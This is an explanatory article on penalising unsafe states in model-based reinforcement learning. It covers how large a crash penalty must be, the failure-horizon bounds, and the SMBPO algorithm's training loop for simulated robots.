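# Penalising unsafe trajectories in model-based reinforcement learning, and the trade-off between safety violations and reward

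## Unsafe states, learned models and the two ways of asking for safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When the agent controls a car or a heavy robot, some errors can injure people or break things. Safe reinforcement learning adds explicit safety constraints. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) includes safety both during learning and after deployment in its definition of the field.

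Many of the experiments use continuous control. The agent reads the positions and speeds of a simulated robot's joints, sets a torque for each joint, and repeats this a fraction of a second later. Because the torques are real numbers, the agent cannot try every possible action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses four such robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Each earns reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large torques. Falling over ends the episode (one run of the task) and counts as a safety violation. For the half-cheetah, the violation is its head touching the ground.

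A safety violation generally means entering a state that the designer has declared unsafe. Such states are often easy to specify. For example, a walking robot should not be lying on its side. Irrecoverable states are harder to list. They are not violations themselves, but every sequence of actions from them leads to one. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that is too close to a pedestrian, and moving too fast, for full braking to stop it in time, so that nothing the driver does can prevent a collision. To list these states in advance, an engineer would need to know how the car responds to its controls. An agent that can predict a short way ahead can find them itself, and it never has to predict further ahead than the time the car takes to stop.

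### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T$ that gives the next state (or the probabilities of various next states), a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability to each possible action. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the aim is a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible:

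$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Discounting keeps this sum finite and gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15}=0.86$ if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Penalties are discounted in the same way, so an accident counts for less the later it happens.

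Most of the algorithms also learn a Q function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

The maximum in this equation determines how the penalty for a crash affects the values of earlier states. If the designer attaches a large penalty to a crash, the last action before it gets a low value. If another action in the same state avoids the crash, the maximum is that action's value, and the state keeps its high value. If every action leads to the crash, the state's own value drops, and the penalty passes back one more step, multiplied by $\gamma$. Irrecoverable states can therefore get low values even though nobody has marked them.

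### Imagining with a learned model

Model-free methods learn a policy or a Q function directly from experience, and they need a lot of it. Murphy cites OpenAI's controller for a robot hand, which needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. These methods also typically have to run into some safety violations before they learn to avoid them.

Model-based reinforcement learning instead repeats a loop. The agent acts for a while and stores what happened. It fits a learned model to the stored data, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then uses the model to generate rollouts, which are simulated sequences of $H$ steps. At each step, the policy picks an action and the model predicts the next state. The agent uses the rollouts to improve the policy, then collects more data with the improved version. (In these experiments the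 "real" environment is itself a simulator, MuJoCo, but the agent has no access to its equations.) The loop is needed because, as Murphy points out, an agent that fits its model once and then optimises against it may reach states for which it has no data and learn the wrong thing from unreliable predictions.

Methods of this kind can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). On the ant task, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as soft actor-critic, the model-free algorithm it uses to train its policy, did after 3 million.

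MBPO trains an ensemble of neural networks on the same pool of data, and each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The networks differ because of randomness in their training. Their predictions should largely agree where data are plentiful but can diverge where data are scarce, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty. At each step of a rollout, the algorithm picks one network at random to make the prediction.

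Even a good model goes wrong over a long rollout, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a short proof of how fast this can happen. Let the model's error in a single step be at most $\epsilon$, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step. If the imagined state is already off by $e_k$ after $k$ steps, the next step can stretch that error to $L e_k$ and adds at most $\epsilon$ of its own. Starting from zero error, this gives

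$$e_k\le\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1})$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $L=1$, the bound is 0.1 after 10 steps and 0.5 after 50. With $L=1.1$, it is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes values of $L$ above 1 as the norm when robots handle objects with frequent contact, and walking also involves constant contact with the ground. These are worst-case figures, and real errors partly cancel. But the bound can also be too low, because it assumes that $\epsilon$ holds everywhere the rollout goes. In practice, a drifting rollout leaves the region covered by the data, and the one-step error grows.

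Optimisation makes matters worse because the search for the best policy favours whatever looks best in the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this includes actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), this failure is called "hallucinating value". In a safety problem, it might mean choosing a gait that the model predicts will keep the robot upright but that tips it over in the simulator.

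The common remedy is to keep rollouts short. On the hopper, Janner and colleagues found their model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but shorter ones trained a better policy, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) still gives the typical length as 1 to 20 steps, although it argues for longer, adaptive rollouts when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Keeping rollouts short may do little harm to safety if accidents follow soon after the point of no return, as with the car, because a short rollout is then enough to predict them.

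An agent can simulate outcomes in its model either when it chooses each action or when it trains a policy. In planning, the agent tries many action sequences in the model at every step, carries out the first action of the best one, observes the resulting state and searches again. In policy learning, it uses simulated rollouts to train a policy that can then respond to a state without any search. Planning is slower, but Murphy notes that a planner can take on a new reward function without the agent having to learn a new policy. Thomas and colleagues chose policy learning, partly because a planner may take too long to compute actions on a real-time robot and partly because a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can miss longer-term rewards. However, a trained policy can keep biases from bad predictions long after it has stopped using the model.

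### A price or a limit

The designer still has to tell the agent that accidents matter, and one way is to penalise them in the reward. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes the common forms, which either subtract a constant from the reward when a violation occurs or replace the reward with a negative number. Thomas and colleagues use a variant in which the agent can never leave an unsafe state and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step from then on. The discounted total is $-C/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ it equals a one-off penalty of $100C$. Nothing else about the problem changes, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it.

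The alternative is to set a limit. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the reward as it is and adds a separate cost function $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from this formulation and call a policy feasible if it respects the limit. The cost need not be an accident. It could be excessive speed, or torque that wears out a joint.

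A standard way to solve a CMDP is to turn the cost limit $d$ back into a penalty. The agent maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is the weight on cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit. While the cost is below the limit, it lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero, which gives reward more relative weight. The designer chooses $d$, and the algorithm searches for a $\lambda$ that meets it. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, so the objective is equivalent to a plain reward penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost.

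An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that, ignoring discounting, a fast gait earns 30 more reward per episode than a slow one but makes the robot fall in one episode out of ten. A penalty of 200 per fall lowers the fast gait's average return by 20 per episode, so the agent still does better by using it and falling now and then. A penalty of 400 lowers it by 40, so the slow gait is better. Under a limit of 0.05 falls per episode on average, the agent can use the fast gait in at most half of its episodes, however much reward that gait earns.

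A designer who wants no violations sets $d=0$, while one who can tolerate some sets a positive $d$ as a budget. A budget is reasonable for wear on a joint, but much less so for hitting pedestrians. Because $J_c$ is an average, a policy can stay within budget by being safe nearly always and very unsafe on rare occasions. A penalty sets no budget, so the agent accepts any violation that gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

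It also matters whether violations during training count, or only those of the final policy. The CMDP's constraint applies to the policy that solves it and does not by itself restrict the policies the agent tries along the way. Ma and colleagues object to model-free constrained methods for this reason, since they can perform many unsafe manoeuvres before they arrive at a safe policy. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) deliberately leaves this problem aside and studies penalties for the sake of the final, optimal controller. Violations during training matter for a robot that learns in a laboratory with people in it, because its falls are physical. A learned model has most to offer here, because some of the accidents can happen in simulated trajectories instead. It cannot prevent all of the real ones. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, for example, begins by collecting data with a random policy,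 before it has a model.

The size of a penalty is hard to choose, even though a penalty looks like the simpler tool. If it is too small, the agent can still gain by violating the constraint. If it is very large, the agent may never learn the task, since a beginner falls when it tries to walk, and an agent penalised heavily for each fall may stop trying. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reported both failures on one task with the ant robot. With a penalty coefficient of 1, policies collected plenty of reward but committed far too many violations. With a coefficient of 5, they kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) found a less abrupt version of the same trade-off on five MuJoCo tasks, and no coefficient that suited every task. According to *Safe Value Functions*, a penalty above the sufficient size does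 not, in theory, harm the optimal policy. However, the agent has to find that policy by exploring, and an arbitrarily large penalty can get in the way.

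## How large the penalty must be

Choosing a penalty by trial and error leads to accidents with every value that is too small. A calculation can replace part of this search, using the range of the task rewards, the discount factor, and the time between an accident becoming unavoidable and happening. The longer that time, the larger the penalty must be.

### The failure horizon of a braking car

Suppose a car that cannot steer is moving at its top speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary pedestrian. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and the agent chooses an action every 0.1 s. Full braking stops the car in 4 s, or 40 steps, after it has travelled 40 m.

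The state is safe if the pedestrian is 60 m ahead, but irrecoverable at 30 m. Even with full braking from the first step, the car reaches the pedestrian after 2 s, still moving at 10 m/s, and gentler braking gets it there sooner. At 39.9 m the state is also irrecoverable, but the collision comes after 3.8 s, when the car has almost stopped. The delay can never exceed 40 steps, because a braking car would be at rest by then. So 40 steps is an upper bound on the failure horizon $H^*$, the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. With a top speed of 30 m/s, the bound would be 60 steps.

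Thomas and colleagues assume that there is a finite $H^*$ such that every sequence of $H^*$ actions from an irrecoverable state leads to a violation. A state is safe if it is neither a violation nor irrecoverable, and an action is safe if it leads to a safe state. Every safe state has at least one safe action, because some endless sequence of actions from that state avoids all violations, and the rest of the sequence still avoids them after the first action. An agent that starts in a safe state can therefore stay safe forever, and the proof below depends on this.

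### A sufficient penalty when nothing is random

Thomas and colleagues modify the task so that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and incurs a terminal cost of $C$ at every step. Other states are unchanged, with rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Their Lemma 3.1 gives a value of $C$ above which every safe action has a higher optimal Q value than every unsafe action in the same state. The proof compares an upper bound on the return after an unsafe action with a lower bound on the optimal return after a safe one.

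After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn $r_{\max}$ at each step until the violation, and put the violation off as long as possible. If that is $H^*$ steps, adding up the discounted rewards before the violation and subtracting the discounted penalties from then on gives an upper limit on its return:

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max}-\frac{\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}\,C$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever. Even if it earns only $r_{\min}$ at every step, its return is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is therefore better whenever this return is above the limit for the unsafe one. Both have the divisor $1-\gamma$, which cancels and leaves

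$$r_{\min}>(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}C$$

Moving the terms without $C$ to one side gives

$$C\gamma^{H^*}>r_{\max}-r_{\min}-r_{\max}\gamma^{H^*}$$

and dividing by $\gamma^{H^*}$ gives the lemma's condition:

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q value. If it starts in a safe state, it picks a safe action, which leads to another safe state, and so on, so it never has an accident.

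With rewards from 0 to 1 the condition becomes $C>1/\gamma^{H^*}-1$, and the numbers come out as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Failure horizon H* | Terminal cost C must exceed | Equivalent one-off penalty P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.495 | 49.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 66.7 | 667 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | 376,000 |

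For the car, with $\gamma=0.99$, a one-off penalty of about 50 is enough, which is the most reward the car could earn in 50 steps.

The proof miscounts by one step. $H^*$ starts when the agent enters the irrecoverable state, but the unsafe action that takes it there is also a step, so the violation can come $H^*+1$ steps after the decision. Replacing $H^*$ with $H^*+1$ in the formula corrects this. At $\gamma=0.99$ the result changes only slightly, from 0.106 to 0.117 for a horizon of 10 and from 0.495 to 0.510 for the car.

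Underestimating $H^*$ does more damage. Suppose a designer believes that accidents take 10 steps and sets the one-off penalty at 10.6, but they actually take 40. An agent that earns 1 per step on its way to the crash collects a discounted total of 33.1, and the penalty, discounted over 40 steps, subtracts only 7.1. If staying safe earns nothing, the agent gains 26 by crashing.

However, the bound is often far larger than a task needs, because it covers the worst case, in which staying safe earns the minimum reward forever and the unsafe route earns the maximum. If the robot has a safe gait worth 0.8 per step and a reckless one worth 1, then with $\gamma=0.99$ and $H^*=10$ it needs no penalty, because it would lose more reward by falling than it would gain from the reckless gait.

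The required penalty depends on the level of the rewards as well as their spread. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, raises the $C$ needed for a horizon of 10 from 0.106 to 1.106, because crashing now lets the agent escape further negative rewards. An "alive bonus" has the opposite effect. The standard versions of several walking tasks give the robot a constant reward for each step it stays upright, and falling ends that reward. If rewards run from 0.1 to 1, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $H^*=10$, the right-hand side of the formula is slightly negative, so ending the episode with no further reward is a sufficient penalty. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their hopper, ant and humanoid tasks because it builds the safety objective into the task reward.

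Later methods have reused this argument. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which concerns agents that learn from a fixed dataset, uses the same comparison over $H^*$ steps to set an upper limit on the estimated Q values of unsafe actions. Training then pushes those estimates below the limit.

### Why a larger penalty leaves the best policy unchanged

*Safe Value Functions* reaches a similar result by a different route. Its Theorem 2 covers a one-off penalty in a deterministic system. If the time from any irrecoverable state to failure has an upper limit $T_f$, then every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold. Unlike the lemma, the paper also shows that these policies earn as much reward as the best policy for the constrained problem.

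A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whether the penalty is 50 or 50 million. Raising the penalty lowers only the returns of policies that fail and doesn't change how the safe policies rank against each other. Once the best policy is a safe one, it therefore remains the best under any larger penalty.

For discrete time steps the threshold in the theorem is

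$$P^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right]$$

Here $R_U$ is the highest reward available in irrecoverable or failed states, and $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for an action that does not lead to a safe state. $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that does lead to one, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy. With rewards from 0 to 1, $V_{\min}=0$ in the worst case. At $\gamma=0.99$, the thresholds for failure times of 10, 40 and 100 steps are 12.7, 52 and 177, compared with 10.6, 49.5 and 173 from Lemma 3.1. The counting slip accounts for part of the gap. The remaining difference of 1 arises because in this version the agent can collect a task reward in the step in which it fails.

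The formula also shows that the threshold rises when rewards are high in irrecoverable states or low in safe ones. *Safe Value Functions* demonstrates both effects with a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with $\gamma=0.6$. When the only reward is 1 for being at the desired orbit, any penalty above zero works, because the satellite receives no reward once failure is unavoidable. If the reward is instead 1 whenever the satellite is near the right distance, whatever its speed, the necessary penalty rises to 111, because the satellite can then receive reward while moving too fast to be saved. Subtracting reward for high speed and for thrust, which lowers the value of safe states, requires a penalty of 136.

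### Short-sighted agents and slow accidents

In the last row of the table, $C$ must exceed 37,600 even though rewards are at most 1, because the penalty is discounted. A penalty 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight with $\gamma=0.99$, but only 0.0027% with $\gamma=0.9$. The agent collects rewards before the accident, with the first at full weight. To make up for the discount, the designer has to multiply the penalty by $1/\gamma^{H^*}$, which grows exponentially with the delay.

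*Safe Value Functions* writes the discount factor as $\gamma=e^{-1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For $\gamma=0.99$, $\tau$ is about 100, and for $\gamma=0.9$ it is about 9.5. The multiplier is then $e^{T_f/\tau}$, so it depends on the time to failure, $T_f$, relative to $\tau$. When $T_f$ is ten times $\tau$, the multiplier is about 22,000.

A more far-sighted agent sometimes needs a larger penalty, as the paper's example of a robot on a shelf shows. The robot drives at constant speed and loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 per second as it falls, and then breaks. If the shelf takes 5 s to cross and the fall lasts 1 s, the paper's formula for the smallest sufficient penalty gives about 59 when $\tau=0.2$ s, 4.4 when $\tau=1$ s and 5.4 when $\tau=10$ s. At $\tau=10$ s,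 the robot discounts the penalty very little, but it also gives more weight to the losses on the long drive to the far end, which makes driving off the near edge more attractive. The choice of $\tau$ also affects which safe behaviour is best, so a designer cannot freely adjust it to suit the penalty.

A better remedy is often to penalise an earlier event. If one irrecoverable state leads to another, *Safe Value Functions* advises penalising the first. A designer might penalise a walking robot when its body tilts beyond recovery rather than when it hits the ground. In the table, cutting the delay from 100 steps to 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ reduces the necessary $C$ from 37,600 to 1.87. The designer must recognise at least some irrecoverable states in advance, and penalising a tilt that the robot could have corrected would rule out some safe behaviour.

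### Robots that balance on the edge

Both results assume an upper limit on the time between the point of no return and the accident. The car's top speed and brakes set such a limit, but a balancing robot may not have one, at least in theory.

When a broom balanced on someone's palm tips slightly past the point of no return, the person can still slow its fall by moving their hand. The closer the broom is to that point, the longer the fall takes. If the overshoot grows tenfold every 0.7 s, a broom that starts a micrometre past the point falls about 2 s later than one that starts a millimetre past it. The fall time has no maximum, because it keeps growing as the starting overshoot shrinks.

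The same thing happens in a wide class of models. Engineers often assume that dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the rates of change in two states differ by at most a constant $K$ times the distance between the states. Suppose the same controls are applied from a safe state at the edge of the safe region and from an irrecoverable state a distance $\epsilon$ away. The gap between the two trajectories is then at most $\epsilon e^{Kt}$ at time $t$. If the safe trajectory stays at least a distance $\delta$ from failure, the other cannot fail before time $\ln(\delta/\epsilon)/K$. This time grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so no single $T_f$ bounds the time to failure from every irrecoverable state.

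*Safe Value Functions* acknowledges the conflict and argues that the bounded failure time is usually closer to what people observe. A standard walking model contains states from which the robot is bound to fall but takes infinitely many steps to do so. Yet calculations with this and similar models show that a walker that can avoid falling can also stop within two steps, and real robots behave much the same way. The paper suggests that models that are good for control are often wrong at the edge of the safe region, which a controller normally avoids. The paper leaves open how to extend the proof to Lipschitz models.

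The paper presents the conflict as general, but the braking car is a counterexample. Its dynamics can be smooth even though any collision with the pedestrian happens within 4 s. The argument above relies on a safe trajectory that keeps its distance from failure, but a car that only just avoids a collision stops right in front of the pedestrian.

Even when time is divided into steps, the balancing robot can take many steps to fall, because a tiny overshoot needs time to grow. The designer can still choose a horizon and compute $C$ from it. The guarantee then covers every irrecoverable state from which the robot must fall within that horizon, but not a thin layer of states just past the edge. If the overshoot grows by 10% a step and the fall takes more than 100 steps, the initial overshoot is below about 1/14,000 of its size at the fall. An agent might still choose to enter this layer if the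 rewards there are high enough, but it would have to steer very precisely.

The proofs assume that the value of each state is exact and separate from the others. But a neural network shares its parameters across all states, so a large negative value on one side of the edge can distort the estimates on the other. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network is used to learn the policy.

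### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

So far, each action has been assumed to have only one possible result. On a wet road, the same braking may stop the car in time once but not the next time, so "irrecoverable" has to be defined in terms of probability. Thomas and colleagues sketch such an extension in an appendix but report no experiments on it.

They call an action $p$-irrecoverable if the probability of ever reaching a violation after it is at least $p$, however well the agent acts from then on. Otherwise the action is $p$-safe. They replace the fixed failure horizon with the assumption that after any $p$-irrecoverable action, a violation follows within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, whatever the agent does. They add that $q$ can be no larger than $p$. The probability of failing within $H$ steps cannot exceed the probability of ever failing, which is only $p$ for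 a borderline action.

The derivation then runs as before. A $p$-safe action might still lead to a violation with probability close to $p$, and in the worst case this happens at once. After an irrecoverable action, the agent might be lucky with probability $1-q$ and earn $r_{\max}$ for ever. Provided that $C$ is large enough to make a trajectory that fails within $H$ steps worth less than zero, the safe action is certain to be better only if

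$$-pC+(1-p)\,r_{\min}>r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H)-q\gamma^H C$$

Collecting the terms in $C$ gives

$$C\,(q\gamma^H-p)>r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H)-(1-p)\,r_{\min}$$

The appendix divides both sides by $q\gamma^H-p$ and takes the result as a lower bound on $C$. But since $q\le p$ and $\gamma^H<1$, that factor is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality. With non-negative rewards, the right-hand side is at least zero, while the left-hand side is at most zero for any $C\ge 0$, so no terminal cost satisfies the condition. The paper does not mention this, although it follows from its remark about $q$.

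A numerical check with $p=q=0.9$, $\gamma=0.99$, $H=10$ and rewards from 0 to 1 confirms this. The appendix combines two bounds on $C$ into a final formula, under which any value above about 44.6 should suffice. But with $C=50$, the first of the two inequalities above becomes $-45 > -40.5$, which is false, and a larger $C$ widens the gap.

The problem is more than a loose estimate in the proof. Suppose $p=0.9$, and a "safe" action leads to a crash at the very next step with probability 0.89, while an "irrecoverable" one leads to a crash ten steps later with probability 0.9. The expected discounted penalty is then 0.88 of the one-off penalty for the "safe" action and 0.81 for the "irrecoverable" one. A heavier penalty therefore pushes the agent towards the "irrecoverable" action, which it was meant to avoid.

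The repair is to separate the two kinds of action. Suppose that after a safe action the agent can keep its probability of ever failing down to $p_0$, while an unsafe action still leads to a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. If $p_0<q\gamma^H$, the factor in front of $C$ is positive. With $r_{\min}=0$, the condition becomes

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H)}{q\gamma^H-p_0}$$

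With $q=0.9$, $\gamma=0.99$, $H=10$ and $p_0=0.01$, $C$ must exceed about 0.23, roughly twice the 0.106 of the deterministic case. Setting $q=1$ and $p_0=0$ recovers Lemma 3.1. The bound on $C$ rises as safe actions become riskier, reaching 0.59 at $p_0=0.5$ and 13.3 at $p_0=0.8$. It becomes infinite at $p_0=q\gamma^H\approx0.814$.

The repair works only if there is a gap between the two kinds of action, and many real systems have no such gap. The criterion of "ever failing" is also strict. If every policy has a 0.1% chance of an accident at each step, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 63%, and over an endless run an accident is certain. Every action then counts as irrecoverable, so the classification is useless. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) adopts the terminal cost and the idea of irrecoverable states, but also estimates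 risk separately, with its own discount factor. With that factor at 0.9, the same 0.1% chance per step gives a discounted risk of about 1%, so the measure can still separate careful policies from careless ones.

*Safe Value Functions* predicts that its results will still hold under randomness if there is a set of states in which the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbances. Where no such set exists, the paper predicts that penalising failures will harm the best policy, and it suggests a limit on risk instead.

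### The Minmax penalty

When accidents are sometimes unavoidable, a designer can still seek the policy with the lowest probability of one. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes every optimal policy minimise that probability, whatever the task rewards. The theory covers tasks without discounting of future rewards that end when the agent reaches one of a set of final states, some of them unsafe.

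They bound the penalty with two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps that a policy can take to reach a final state. Controllability, written $K$ here because $C$ is already in use, is the smallest non-zero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state. A one-off penalty is large enough if

$$P>\frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,D}{K}$$

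A riskier policy's failure probability exceeds a safer policy's by at least $K$, so the riskier policy loses at least $PK$ more in penalties. It can gain at most $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})D$ in extra task reward, provided that zero lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If $PK$ is greater than this maximum gain, the safer policy has the higher return after penalties.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the effect of the penalty with a short chain of states. A similar chain, with invented numbers, shows how the bound works. From the start, the agent can take a short path of 2 steps, which ends in a hazard with probability 0.2, or a long path of 10 steps, which ends in one with probability 0.1. Each step gives a reward of −1. The short path has an expected return of $-2-0.2P$ and the long one $-10-0.1P$, so the agent prefers the long path once $P$ exceeds 80. With rewards from −1 to 0, $D=10$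 and $K=0.1$, the bound is 100. It is higher than 80 because it must also cover tasks where the steps of the short path give a reward of 0, and there the agent prefers the long path only once $P$ exceeds 100.

Any penalty above the bound produces the safest policy, but the chain also shows that a smaller penalty can do so. A penalty of 90 is below the bound and still sends the agent along the long path, so the bound is not an exact threshold. Proving that every smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy would require treating $K$ as the largest difference in risk between two policies, when it is defined as the smallest. The 2024 work claims only a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty, and it states that computing the exact value is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

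The controllability term, $K$, is the problematic part of the formula. An agent that can choose between paths at random can change its risk by an arbitrarily small amount, so the smallest difference in risk is meaningful only for deterministic policies. In a task with continuous actions, a slight change in steering angle may also change the risk by an arbitrarily small amount, in which case $K$ can be zero and the bound infinite.

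For practical use, the group therefore estimates a penalty from the values the agent learns. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) tracks the lowest and highest estimated values of any state and uses their difference as the penalty. This rule adds no settings to tune, and the paper reports that agents learn safe policies with it in high-dimensional continuous control. However, the rule does not divide by controllability. In the chain above, exact value estimates would give a penalty of about 10, but the long path requires 80. Errors in the estimates during learning could raise the penalty, but the rule does not ensure that they raise it enough.

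## Training a policy on short imagined rollouts

A penalty for accidents changes an agent's behaviour only if accidents appear in its training data. Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), which Thomas and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, uses a learned model to generate many simulated accidents for the agent to learn from. SMBPO extends MBPO by adding the terminal cost $C$ and a function that identifies unsafe states, and it reduces to MBPO when $C=0$.

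### The training loop

After collecting some initial data with a random policy, the agent runs one episode with its current policy. It adds each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) to a store of real experience, which also holds all earlier episodes.

Next, the algorithm refits the ensemble to everything in the store. For each component of the next state, and for the reward, every network outputs a Gaussian distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training makes the observed outcomes as probable as possible under these distributions. For an outcome $x$, this means minimising

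$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma$$

The first term grows with the error, especially when $\sigma$ is small, and the second grows with $\sigma$. For an error of fixed size, the sum is lowest when $\sigma$ equals that size. A well-fitted network should therefore predict a $\sigma$ about as large as its typical error, at least on its training data. Thomas and colleagues give each network 2,000 training updates every 250 real steps. In their outline of the algorithm, they instead refit the networks after each episode, which could last up to 1,000 steps if the robot stays upright.

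The algorithm then recomputes $C$ with the formula from Lemma 3.1, using the lowest and highest rewards observed so far. The formula also needs $H^*$, which is unknown. The outline does not specify a substitute, but the rollout length $H$ is the natural choice. With $H=10$, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards from −1 to 3, $C$ must exceed 1.42, equivalent to a one-off penalty of 142. If the robot later finds a faster gait that earns 5 per step, the equivalent penalty rises to 163. The agent can keep its old data, because the algorithm uses $C$ only when training the Q function.

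The algorithm starts each imagined rollout from a state drawn at random from the store of real experience. The current policy and the learned model then produce $H$ further steps, which go into a second store. Because a rollout can start at any point in an episode, a ten-step rollout can cover a stumble at step 900 as easily as one at step 5. Earlier methods often started every rollout from the beginning of the task, so they needed much longer rollouts to reach the later stumble. Janner and colleagues ran 400 rollouts per real step and, on the hopper, lengthened them from 1 to 15 steps during training. Thomas and colleagues tried lengths of 5 and 10, found 10 slightly better, and used it for every task.

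Finally, soft actor-critic uses both stores to train two kinds of network. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, and the actor is the policy. Each batch has 256 transitions, of which 10% are real. For every transition, the algorithm computes a target value

$$y=r+\gamma V(s')$$

$$V(s')=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{C}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } s' \text{ is unsafe}\\[2mm] \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

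and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$. Here $\bar Q$ is a copy of the critic that changes slowly, which keeps the targets stable. The term with $\alpha$ rewards randomness, so that the policy keeps trying different actions. To limit overestimation, the algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher Q values, again with some reward for randomness.

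### One imagined fall

Suppose the one-off penalty is 142 and a rollout starts from a stored state in which the hopper is upright. The policy makes the hopper lunge forward, and in the next three imagined states it is tipping, then toppling, then fallen. Once the hopper is tipping, no action can prevent the fall. Each step earns a reward of 2.

The last transition leads to an unsafe state, so its target is $2-0.99\times142$, or about −139. As the critic learns this, the toppling state's value drops to −139. The target for the step before it is then $2-0.99\times139$, or −135, and by the same calculation the lunge itself gets −132. (These figures leave out the reward for randomness.)

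From the upright state, the robot can also make a short hop, which keeps it safe and earns 1 per step for ever, worth 100 in total. If the policy still lunges half the time, the state's value is the average of 100 and −132, or −16. An action that leads to this state therefore looks bad too, even though the state is safe. But the policy update makes the short hop more likely, and once the lunges stop, the state's value rises to 100.

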